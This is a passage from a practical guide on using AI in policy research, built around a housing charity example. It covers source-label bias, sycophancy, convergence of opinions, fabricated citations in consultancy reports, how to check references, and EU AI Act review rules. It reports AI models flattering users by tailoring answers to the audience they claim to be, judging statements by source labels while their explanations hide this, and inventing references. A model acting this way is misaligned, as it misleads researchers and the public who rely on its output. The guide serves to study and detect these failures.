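Suppose a landlords' association publishes a paper admitting that evictions are too easy. A human reader might take the paper more seriously because the association is arguing against its own interests. If a charity's AI tool rates the paper as less credible for the same reason, it could rank some of the most persuasive evidence last.

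The size of the effect depends on the subject. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate 4,800 statements under ten different attributions. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered the DeepSeek model's agreement with it by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with naming no source. For statements about international relations, agreement fell by about 24 points.

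Readers cannot reliably detect this bias from the model's stated reasons. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 under the name of a university research institute and 0.58 under the name of an anti-nuclear foundation. The model explained that the foundation was unlikely to hold such a view. But *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels such as "expert", "human" and "LLM" changed models' verdicts even though the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

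### Agreement that is not independent

Convergence occurs when many users receive similar framings from AI and mistake the similarity for independent agreement. Suppose each of three researchers has a 50 per cent chance of overlooking legal aid as a way to reduce evictions. If they work separately, all three will overlook it 12.5 per cent of the time. If they all start from the same chatbot's list, which has a 50 per cent chance of omitting it, they may all overlook it half the time.

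*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on opinion writing. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced another paragraph from the person's numerical rating, notes or full text, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, such as how confident the writer seemed, without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. On 22 of the attributes, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than the ones people had written themselves. No two models shifted an attribute significantly in opposite directions.

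Those ratings mostly concern how writers came across and do not show that everyone proposed the same policies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed more broadly that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In one of its tests, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and found more than two clusters on each of 12 topics. It attributed much of the measured similarity to all the texts answering the same prompt.

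How far models converge is therefore still disputed. But a researcher who asks a second chatbot should not count its agreement as a second opinion. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of the American tariffs of April 2025. Observers traced them to a simple formula that several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. Nobody has proved that officials got the formula from a chatbot. If they did, asking another one could have reassured them, though the chatbots also warned that the formula was simplistic.

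### When the writer's own view changes

An AI tool can also change what the writer believes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

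Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, on topics including the death penalty and standardised testing. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept its suggestions, according to a summary by Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

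One possible mechanism is what *Reactive Writers* (2026) calls reactive writing. People stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the AI's suggestions. They are still thinking, but about points the AI has chosen.

The researchers deliberately made these assistants biased, so the experiments do not show how much an ordinary chatbot changes its users' opinions. Röttger and colleagues did not bias their models, but readers still found the AI-assisted writers more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8). Most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they edited the AI paragraph only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. A researcher at a think tank might approve a draft that sounds more confident than she is.

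### Checks on framing

Helming and Marsh recommend several checks as part of a longer procedure with a named owner and checker. Researchers use some of these checks to measure bias in models, but none of the experiments above tests whether they improve an organisation's reports.

The simplest safeguard is for the owner to write down her own framing before using AI. She lists who is affected, what they want and which trade-offs matter, sends the list to the checker, and marks anything she adds after using the chatbot. For the charity, this might take 20 minutes. It may not protect the owner from influence, since everyone in Röttger and colleagues' study had written their own paragraph before seeing the AI's, and most still preferred the AI's. However, the list lets the checker see what changed and ask why. A detailed list is probably better than a few headings, because the AI's average distortion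 was about half as large when it worked from a person's full paragraph as when it had only a numerical rating.

A swap test checks for sycophancy. The owner asks the same question in separate chats and changes only the stated audience or concern, for instance by writing once as a tenants' charity and once as a landlords' association. If the recommendation or the account of the evidence changes, she should not present either answer as neutral. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used the same method on a larger scale, with 256 paired comparisons of each kind for every model it tested. It separated shifts towards the user's country from shifts away from it and from differences with no direction. A single pair may differ by chance, so the charity should run each version a few times. The test can't reveal a default that both audiences receive, such as an answer that starts with emergency loans.

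The owner can check for source-label bias by asking the tool to assess an argument without naming its source, then comparing the result with the labelled version. This can expose a gap between the two ratings, but it is less clear that the unlabelled one is right. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels changed the ratings of identical research proposals, but says it is still uncertain whether withholding labels reliably removes the bias.

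Loi also objects that ignoring sources is not neutral. When a reader cannot verify a claim directly, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose. I think he is right, and the practical answer is to have the tool assess the reasoning without the source's name, then have a person decide whether the source is in a position to know.

None of these studies tested the advice to ask for the opposing case. The owner might ask the chatbot to criticise the charity's shortlist as a small landlord would, and then as a tenant with no savings would. This can reveal a missing argument, but a model that readily produces whatever argument the user requests gives little indication of which case is stronger.

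Assigning a model a role does little to protect against sycophancy. When Fu and colleagues gave political personas to five models, the personas changed the models' initial positions but had almost no effect on how far the user's views moved them. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that instructing a model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the distortion.

The remaining check is to consult people outside the process, including those whom the policy would affect. In the guidelines' traffic scenario, a manager asks experts for their own proposals before showing them the AI-assisted shortlist. The charity could do the same with tenants. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research suggesting that groups solve problems better when they keep independently generated ideas from converging too early.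 That supports asking for proposals before showing the shortlist, though the research comes from other kinds of task. A few hour-long conversations take longer than another prompt, but tenants may know things that nobody has written down.

### Whether AI narrows or widens the work

People also frame questions badly without AI. A funder who pays for a report on rent arrears has already partly decided what causes evictions. Staff reuse last year's headings, and colleagues who studied the same subject tend to overlook the same options. AlgorithmWatch concedes that bias and unclear influences on decisions existed in government long before chatbots.

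People are also swayed by labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained fallacies. People gave the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when a label said a human had written them and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings hardly changed, which suggests that a model could be the fairer judge in some cases. These labels concerned human or AI authorship, while those in Loi's study concerned political organisations, so the two results are compatible.

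AI can also widen the range of options a researcher considers. A researcher at a ten-person charity may know only housing law and have no colleagues in public health or transport. She can ask AI which groups her list leaves out and get suggestions from those fields within a minute. An organisation that bans AI at the start of a project would lose this advantage.

AI can help each user while making ideas across the field less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that when writers received story ideas from AI, readers judged their stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike. If something similar happens with policy, each think tank's list of options could grow longer while the lists become more alike. No organisation would notice the similarity, because each sees only its own list.

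A fair test would give many teams the same policy question and let a random half of them use AI. People affected by the policy, and experts who had not seen the teams' work, would separately list the options and interests they considered important. AI would be a net gain if the teams using it covered more of those lists without their answers becoming more alike, and could still give their own reasons for their recommendations. It would be a net loss if they covered less, or if they covered about the same but all missed the same things.

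The charity cannot run that experiment, but it can compare its lists from before and after AI use over, say, ten projects. AI is probably widening its work if staff keep many of the additions and tenants independently raise the same points. AI is probably narrowing the work if the final reports keep favouring whatever the chatbot listed first, while options from the original lists disappear without a recorded reason.

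## Checking sources, figures and inferences

Verification means comparing a claim with the source or data it rests on. It is the most basic check on AI-assisted research, though it does not test how a report frames its question. Several large organisations have recently published reports that would have failed this check.

A checker has four things to establish about a claim and its reference:

- Existence: is there such a source?
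- Support: does the source contain what the writer attributes to it?
- Figures: did the writer copy the number, date or name correctly?
- Inference: does the writer's conclusion follow from what the source shows?

Suppose a draft of the housing charity's report states that evictions in a borough reached 1,240 because the council closed an advice centre, and cites the council's annual housing report. That report exists, so an editor who checked only that it exists would approve the reference. But its table counts eviction notices, many of which never lead to an eviction, so it does not support the claim. The figure in the table is 1,420, so someone has also swapped two digits. And notices had been rising just as fast for two years before the centre closed, so the figures don't show that the closure caused the rise.

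A fabricated reference cites a source that does not exist. Many references are instead garbled, mixing real and invented details, such as a real article under the wrong title. A reader may still be able to find the source, but the error suggests that the writer did not have it open when citing it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. An academic at the University of Sydney saw that it cited a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, and knew immediately that the book did not exist, according to GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and fabricated references.

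On 22 August, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review sent the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspect references, in an email the department has since released. Two books attributed to Crawford did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams apparently did not exist either. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte had given it the wrong title. The journalist added that Deloitte had used it to justify design principles for the system, although Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The Carney reference therefore barely passes a check that the source exists, and it fails a check that the source supports the claim.

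Five days later the journalist found more serious errors. Deloitte had quoted a federal judge, misspelling her name, and attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. It had also cited the case in three places under the number of an unrelated migration case.

In a letter of 2 September, later released by the Australian Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project. They had used it to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format citations". A language model asked to complete a partial citation may invent the missing details, but many organisations would probably allow this use without further checks because formatting sounds harmless.

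Several people had a chance to catch the errors. Three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. The nonexistent books had no links, so testing links could not have exposed them. Deloitte's staff had received training on the importance of comparing AI output with source materials, and Deloitte wrote in September that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Presumably staff had reviewed the report, but not in the way the firm's own rules required.

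The later correction was more thorough. A spreadsheet released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations marks each footnote as "Accurate" or "Review required", usually with a link or a note. Besides the invented works, it lists a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and two authors with their first names swapped. A small charity could copy this format at no cost.

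On 26 September, Deloitte sent the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a corrected version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. According to the review's page, the department published that version in October and replaced it on 3 February 2026. The notice refers only to "identified corrections", which may have had nothing to do with AI.

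### How much Deloitte repaid

Published accounts of Deloitte's refund range from about A$97,000 to A$440,000, but the correct figure is A$97,587. In a letter of 8 September, the employment department demanded repayment of the final instalment, which it put at A$97,587.11 including tax. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that finance officials gave a Senate hearing the same figure in October. A department spokesperson then confirmed to CFO Dive, a business news site, that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or about 22 per cent.

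The business magazine Raconteur reports a refund of A$440,000, which is actually the contract price. iAfrica puts the refund at $290,000. That is probably the contract price in US dollars, because Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) converts A$439,000 into $289,000. Both journalists seem to have mistaken the contract price for the refund, which is easy to do with or without AI. A checker who confirmed only that the number appeared in a source would have approved both versions.

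Besides the refund, Deloitte faced a review of its status as an approved government supplier, which the finance department was conducting in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law.

### Failures at other organisations

In November 2025 a news outlet, The Independent, reported that Deloitte's C$1.6 million health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least four citations to works that do not exist. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the plan. iAfrica reports that the province's terms for government tenders now require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI.

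The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources that AI had made up. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, iAfrica writes, citing Der Spiegel. That is about 5 per cent, so anyone who checked only a few footnotes may well have found no errors.

GPTZero, which discovered the errors at four more firms, has an interest in finding them, since its articles on these cases promote its own checking tool. But it publishes the references it objects to, so others can look them up, and the Financial Times verified its findings on KPMG and PwC. Readers cannot easily check its estimates of the likelihood that AI wrote a text, so its lists of errors are better evidence.

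In May 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined an EY Canada report on loyalty-scheme fraud. Raconteur reports that GPTZero judged 16 of the report's 27 citations to be to nonexistent sources, and that another four might not exist online. The 16 could be slightly too high, because GPTZero counted some dead links as hallucinations, and publishers may have removed those pages. EY also cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. The same title had appeared in a blog post six months earlier, so EY's staff or their AI tool may have copied the invention from someone else's website.

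EY's report also contradicted itself. The summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and put the unused share at up to half. A later page gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. A reader can catch this kind of error without checking any sources. EY removed the report from its website and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to The Indian Express. By then, an article citing the report had run in more than 60 Australian newspapers.

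GPTZero found that 28 of the 45 references in KPMG's October 2025 report on customer experience and AI agents cited a real source but gave a wrong title or other false details. Another 12 were too vague or flawed to trace, and five were accurate. GPTZero also judged about half of the report's claims fake or misattributed, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*. The Decoder reports that the organisations KPMG had named as examples disputed what it wrote about them, and that KPMG pulled the report from several websites.

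The case of PwC Middle East shows most clearly why checkers need to confirm that a source supports the text as well as that it exists. In four of its reports, GPTZero classed only four citations as fake, but many of the genuine sources did not support the text. One report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but the International Energy Agency source it cited gives 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects that an AI tool confused charging points with electric cars sold. Another report said that four governments use a PwC method called Citizen Pulse, but none of the pages it cited for this mentions the method. A footnote about a JPMorgan project led to a teenage blogger with 280 followers, according to the Irish Times, which reprinted the Financial Times article. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

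In the latest case, GPTZero judged 15 of the 89 sources in Accenture's report on AI in African farming to be invented or combined from several real ones, according to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The report also ranked Ghana 47th in an index of governments' readiness for AI, although the index places it 141st. Cawley (2026) reports in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* that Accenture is correcting the report but blames human error and denies that AI invented anything. GPTZero concedes that its analysis does not prove AI wrote the text.

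The cause of the error makes no difference to a reader who wants to know about Ghana, but it matters to Accenture. A person's mistake in copying a rank is likely to be isolated, whereas an AI tool that invented one source has probably invented others in the same list.

Outsiders found the errors in all these cases, as they did in South Africa's withdrawn AI policy. This doesn't show that internal checks always fail. As Dagens PS points out, such cases can't show how many errors firms catch before publication, because nobody hears about those.

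### How common fabricated references are

Raconteur describes two studies of how common fabricated references are in academic papers. One, published in The Lancet, found them in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers in early 2026, 12 times the rate in 2023. The other found that 2 per cent of citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), an online repository, were hallucinated. It counted 146,932 hallucinated citations in major repositories in 2025.

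The Lancet's figure is a share of papers and SSRN's is a share of citations, so the difference between them is larger than it looks. If 2 per cent of citations were fabricated and spread evenly, more than half of all papers with 40 references would contain at least one. The two studies may have used different detection methods, but the difference may also arise because anyone can post a paper on SSRN before reviewers or copy editors have seen it. Think tanks and charities also publish without a journal's checks, so SSRN's rate is probably more relevant to them.

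Peer review can miss invented citations too. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found them in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, although at least three reviewers had passed each paper. The organisers replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, because the authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted citation. This defence is fair if the real source exists and supports the claim, but readers cannot check that unless the authors identify the source.

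People misrepresented sources long before chatbots existed. In 2025, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled studies of medical articles and found that roughly 17 per cent of quotations were inaccurate, meaning that the cited source did not fully support the statement. About half of these errors were serious. If the charity's writers do no better, about five of its 60 references will seriously misrepresent their source, while one or two will be invented if fabrication occurs at SSRN's rate. A charity that checks only for fabricated references may therefore miss most of its bad ones.

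### Checking the charity's 60 references

Suppose each of the charity's 60 references has a 2 per cent chance of being invented. The chance that all are genuine is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 per cent, so the chance that at least one is invented is about 70 per cent. This assumes that the references are independent. Invented references probably come in batches, for example when a researcher pastes in a list from a chatbot. Fewer reports would then contain invented references, but those that did would contain several.

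If three of the 60 references are invented, which is close to the error rate in the ENISA report, a checker who looks up ten at random has a 57 per cent chance of missing all three (50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58). If she looks up 30, the chance is still 12 per cent.

Checking all 60 is much better, even if the checker sometimes makes mistakes. If she catches each invented reference 90 per cent of the time, she finds all three 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and almost never misses them all. The table's figures for samples are based on her making no mistakes, so they overstate how well sampling works.

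| Check | Finds at least one of the three | Finds all three | Invented references left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 43% | Under 1% | 2.5 |
| 30 at random | 88% | 12% | 1.5 |
| All 60, catching 90% | 99.9% | 73% | 0.3 |
| All 60 by two independent checkers, each catching 90% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 0.03 |

Checking a sample of references can show that a list contains invented sources, but the unchecked references may include more. The checker who looks up 30 references has an 88 per cent chance of finding a problem, but if she corrects only what she finds, the charity will probably still publish at least one invented source. Sampling therefore makes sense only if finding a single invented reference leads to a check of the whole list.

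Even then, a sample from a short list has to be large to be reassuring. The checker would need to look up 38 of the 60 references to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. At that point it makes more sense to look up all 60, which takes five hours at five minutes each. Comparing each with the text takes about 15 hours. If the charity cannot spare that time, it would do better to cite only 30 sources, all of which someone has read.

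Sampling is more useful for long lists of similar items. Suppose an AI tool has extracted 1,000 figures from council documents and 5 per cent are wrong. A random sample of 60 would miss all 50 errors only about 4 per cent of the time, and it would give a rough estimate of the error rate. That may be enough for a database in which a few errors hardly change the totals, but someone should always trace a figure in a press release to its source. They should do the same for any claim that accuses a named person or organisation, because one error there can do as much damage as many errors elsewhere.

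### What software can check

Software can do much of the checking that cited sources exist. Free databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex hold records of many millions of scholarly works, and a program can search them for every title in a reference list within minutes. Accenture cited an "East African Journal of Digital Development" that neither database contains. The program should also compare authors, year, journal and title with the database's record, because a garbled reference can look like a match if only some of the details have to agree. The search is less useful for council reports, court orders and charity publications, many of which are missing from these databases.

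A link checker opens each web address and reports those that fail. A failed link may only mean that the page has moved or that someone typed a space in the address. A working link is also weak evidence that a reference is correct. Three of Accenture's rejected references led to the home pages of real organisations rather than to the documents cited. Searching the reference list for "utm_source=chatgpt.com" can also help, because this text shows that an address came from ChatGPT. GPTZero found it in a link in one of PwC's reports. The source may be good, but someone should check that a person has read it.

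Quotations are the easiest thing to check automatically, because a program can search the source for the exact words. A search would have immediately exposed the invented quotation attributed to the Australian judge, if the program had the right court order. Scanned documents and translated quotations need more care.

Matching figures automatically is riskier. A program checking a claim about 13 million charging points may find "13 million" next to cars in a document about electric vehicles and report a match. As in the emissions experiment, the hardest part of checking a number is knowing what it counts, so the checker has to read the column heading, the unit, the year and usually the footnote under the table.

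A language model can do more than simple matching. Given the Carney article and Deloitte's sentence about it, a current model would probably detect that the two disagree, and the check takes seconds. The charity should use such a tool to find problems rather than to approve references. If the checker reads only the references that the tool flags, she will miss the problems it misses, as in the cockpit experiments.

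It is also hard to know how good any particular tool is. GPTZero writes that its investigations have "proven the accuracy" of its software, but a list of errors the software found cannot show how many it missed or how often it rejects genuine references. A charity can roughly estimate both by planting errors, as it would to test a human checker. It can alter ten references in an old report it has already checked, then count the alterations the tool misses and the genuine references it flags.

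Judging an inference requires knowledge of the subject. The reviewer has to ask, for example, what else could explain a rise in evictions, whether findings from Glasgow apply to Cornwall, and whether "linked to" in the source has become "caused by" in the draft. AI can suggest such objections, but someone at the organisation still has to decide which are serious, because they may have to defend the conclusion in public.

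She should also trace important claims to their original sources. EY credited one statistic, that 72 per cent of loyalty schemes had reported theft or fraud, to one company on page 6 and to another on page 11. It seems to have come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Two websites that repeat the same survey count as only one piece of evidence, and so do a flawed report and a chatbot answer based on it.

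### AI screening and extraction in systematic reviews

Systematic reviews have some of the most demanding rules for checking sources. Researchers try to find every study that bears on a question, using a method set out in advance. They screen perhaps thousands of abstracts to decide which studies qualify, then extract figures from those that do. Usually two people do at least part of this work independently and compare their answers.

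RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is guidance on using AI in reviews of research evidence. In 2025 four organisations that set standards for these reviews, including Cochrane in medicine and the Campbell Collaboration in social policy, endorsed it in a joint statement. Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They may use it if they can show that it will not undermine the rigour of their methods, and they must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement. The condition about rigour is the most demanding because reviewers need evidence that the tool works on the task in question, which a supplier's general claims do not provide.

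Some of that evidence now favours AI. In a 2025 preprint, Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system they built from OpenAI's language models. In screening, it kept 96.7 per cent of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7 per cent. Both discarded about 98 per cent of the studies that did not belong. In extracting data, it was right 93.1 per cent of the time, against 79.7 per cent for people. The developers were testing their own system on medical research, so a charity using a general chatbot on council reports may get worse results. Still, a reviewer cannot simply assume that screening everything by hand is the more careful method.

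Also in 2025, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested a more cautious arrangement in reviews already under way. A language model extracted the data and a person checked its work. The extracted data were correct 91 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when people did all the work, and the arrangement saved a median of 41 minutes per study. About one item in 11 was still wrong after this check.

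Policy research often involves messier sources than medical trials. The Global Data Barometer, an index of how countries govern and share data, relies on researchers in each country to answer detailed survey questions and attach evidence for every answer. In mid-2025, its researchers tested how well AI could do this by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the data protection laws of 34 countries and asking it the survey's questions about them. The model's answers matched the human experts' about 62 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on basic provisions set out in a particular clause, and lower on newer topics such as group privacy, where the answer depends on interpretation or on other laws.

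In several of the mismatches, the AI had found relevant provisions that the experts had partly overlooked in long documents. The 62 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy, and an organisation that treats its staff's answers as correct may underrate its AI tool.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to find the evidence for Brazil themselves, using the modes that search the web at length. All three found the country's main data protection law, but none found all the rules on data sharing, which are spread over many documents. Gemini's results focused on personal data law, whereas ChatGPT's covered more kinds of policy in less depth, so the choice of tool affected which evidence a researcher would see.

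When the AI tools did the whole task, from search to answer, their answers differed from the human researchers' on 42 per cent of questions on average. They differed on two of 12 questions about data protection and 17 of 25 about land ownership records. In one case, a tool cited a button labelled "API Access" as evidence that the public could download a data set in bulk, but it could not press the button to check whether it worked.

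This last test covered one country, with simple instructions and tools that are now more than a year old. Newer AI agents can operate websites, so that failure may already be avoidable. The large difference in results between data protection and land records is more likely to last, because it reflects how scattered the evidence is. RAISE's condition therefore has to apply task by task, since good results on a single, well-organised law would not have justified using the same tool on land records.

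The housing charity can run a small version of this test before it uses AI to fill in its evidence table. A researcher and the AI tool independently extract the figures from the same ten documents, and a colleague checks the documents wherever the figures differ. The colleague should also check a few of the matching figures, because both the researcher and the tool may have recorded the number of eviction notices as the number of evictions.

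## What EU law counts as human review of a published text

In the European Union, checking the facts in an AI-written text before publication can now affect whether the publisher has to label it. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires organisations to disclose that they used AI to generate or manipulate a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

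The Act does not define these terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, provide the detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. In July the European Commission (2026) had approved only a draft, which was to apply after translation and formal adoption. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

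### Which texts the rule covers

The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation or professional that decides to use an AI system and how. For the housing charity's report, the charity is the deployer, not the research officer who typed the prompts. It remains the deployer even if a freelancer uses AI on its behalf and under its control. The European Commission contrasts this with a company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, a charity that buys a finished report from a consultancy may not be the deployer, although readers will still expect it to answer for the contents.

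The labelling rule also applies only if AI generated or manipulated the text itself. Under the Article's wording, a report needs no label if its authors used AI to find studies and extract figures but wrote every sentence themselves, even if nobody reviewed the report and an AI tool chose all of its evidence. The guidelines do not discuss this case. In the British government trial, researchers used AI twice as often for literature search as for writing, so the rule probably does not cover much of what research organisations do with AI.

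Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people could read it, whether or not they pay. Professional correspondence, documents on an internal network and messages to a small closed group do not count. A think tank's private briefing for a minister therefore seems to need no label, though it may have more influence than anything on the think tank's website.

The text must also be meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter of public interest. The European Commission takes this to mean anything relevant to society, even if only locally, that merits public debate. Its list includes public services, fundamental rights, public health and economic developments. Housing is not on the list, but a report on evictions almost certainly qualifies. Advertisements generally fall outside the rule unless they make claims about topics such as health or sustainability.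 A fundraising leaflet that claims evictions have doubled is probably closer to a report than to an advertisement.

The Act's exclusion for scientific research covers only AI systems developed and put into service solely for that purpose, so a think tank that uses a general chatbot cannot rely on it. The labelling rule also covers text drafted before the rule applied but published afterwards. A report that AI wrote in July 2026 needs no label if the charity published it that month, but it needs one if the charity published it in September without review.

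### What a reviewer has to do

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses their authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of its information and the trustworthiness of its sources.

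Several common practices fall short:

- checking only spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy without applying it to the text
- leaving the review to software
- approving the text without engaging with its substance

In one of the Commission's examples, articles still need a label though a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then checks the grammar. The charity's checker can presumably use software to look for bad references, as long as she examines the substance herself.

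This test is less demanding than the four conditions for real accountability (knowledge, time, competence and the power to reject). The definition of human review requires competence, and the definition of editorial control requires the power to reject. Because the Act requires only one of these, a housing expert who cannot stop the report may be enough, and so may a director who can stop it but is not a housing expert. Neither definition mentions time or requires the reviewer to know which passages came from AI.

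The guidelines also don't specify how many facts a reviewer has to check. A reviewer who looks up only ten of the charity's 60 references could easily miss several invented ones. On a cautious reading, someone should check every factual claim that matters to the report.

Two earlier failures suggest where the line might fall, although neither was subject to this rule. The office of South Africa's communications minister gave robust feedback on the draft AI policy but did not examine the bibliography. If nobody else had checked the sources, that would probably not count as review, because review requires at least fact-checking. Deloitte's staff reviewed their report for the Australian government and corrected some errors but missed others. Their review might well count, because the guidelines describe what a reviewer must do without specifying how many errors she must find. An unlabelled text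 can therefore comply with the law and still contain invented sources.

One of the Commission's examples does not fit its definition of human review well. The Commission accepts AI-generated public safety warnings that a public official has approved before publication, without mentioning any examination of the facts. The official presumably has to check the warning too, since the guidelines rule out cursory approval, but a hurried organisation could easily read the example as permission to publish with approval alone.

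### AI edits after approval

The exception no longer applies if AI substantively edits the text after sign-off. Suppose the charity's checker approves a sentence stating that eviction notices rose by 12 per cent, and the communications officer then asks a chatbot to shorten the page. If the chatbot writes that evictions rose by 12 per cent, the checker's approval does not cover that claim because she never saw it.

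The European Commission does not define a substantive edit. Correcting a misspelt word presumably does not count, but completing citations, as Deloitte did with AI at the end of its project, does. The Commission also does not state in its guidelines that a second review restores the exception, but it probably would, since a person would then have examined the final text. It is simpler to finish all AI editing before the checker starts.

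### Who holds editorial responsibility

Whoever holds editorial responsibility has ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for its review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the organisation itself. EU media law uses "editorial responsibility" to mean effective control over what a media service publishes. The European Commission treats editorial responsibility under the AI Act as a separate concept that can also apply outside the media, so a charity can hold this responsibility.

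The identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or function should be public and easy to find. The charity would only need to give its name and an address for its head of research, and need not name the owner of a particular report. Online, these details can appear in the website's terms and conditions. But the Commission does not let a publisher hide the label there, because people often don't read terms of use.

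### Five cases

The guidelines answer three of these cases directly. The other two answers are inferences.

| Text | Does it need a label? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The charity's report, with chapters drafted by AI | Not if a competent person has reviewed it and the charity holds editorial responsibility | Inference from the example of an academic blog with internal peer review |
| A newsletter for members | Depends on how open the membership is and what the newsletter covers | Inference from the general test for publication |
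| An AI translation of an article written by a person | Not if a person has reviewed the translation and someone holds editorial responsibility | Guidelines |
| An AI summary added to the report after approval | Yes | Guidelines |
| An internal memo | No | Guidelines |

The newsletter is the hardest case. If anyone can join the charity for £10 and 3,000 people have, membership works much like a subscription, and the newsletter is probably published. If it goes only to eight partner advice centres, the recipients look like a closed group, and it is probably not published. A newsletter that only announces the date of the summer party does not concern a matter of public interest, however many people receive it. If a published newsletter discusses housing policy, the exception for reviewed text applies, as it does to the report.

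The reviewer of a translation has to be able to judge its substance, so she presumably needs to read both languages. Approval of an English original does not cover a later AI translation into French, because the translation can introduce new errors.

Under the guidelines, content that AI modifies or supplements after sign-off counts as AI-generated or manipulated, so adding the summary could mean the charity has to label the whole report. However, the EU's voluntary code of practice allows publishers to label only the part that AI produced, where appropriate. Labelling only the summary therefore seems defensible if nobody has used AI on the chapters since they were approved. Having someone check a one-page summary would usually take less time than working out how much to label.

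The memo is exempt only while it stays inside the organisation. If the charity posts it on its website as a briefing, it becomes a published text and needs review or a label.

### The Code of Practice

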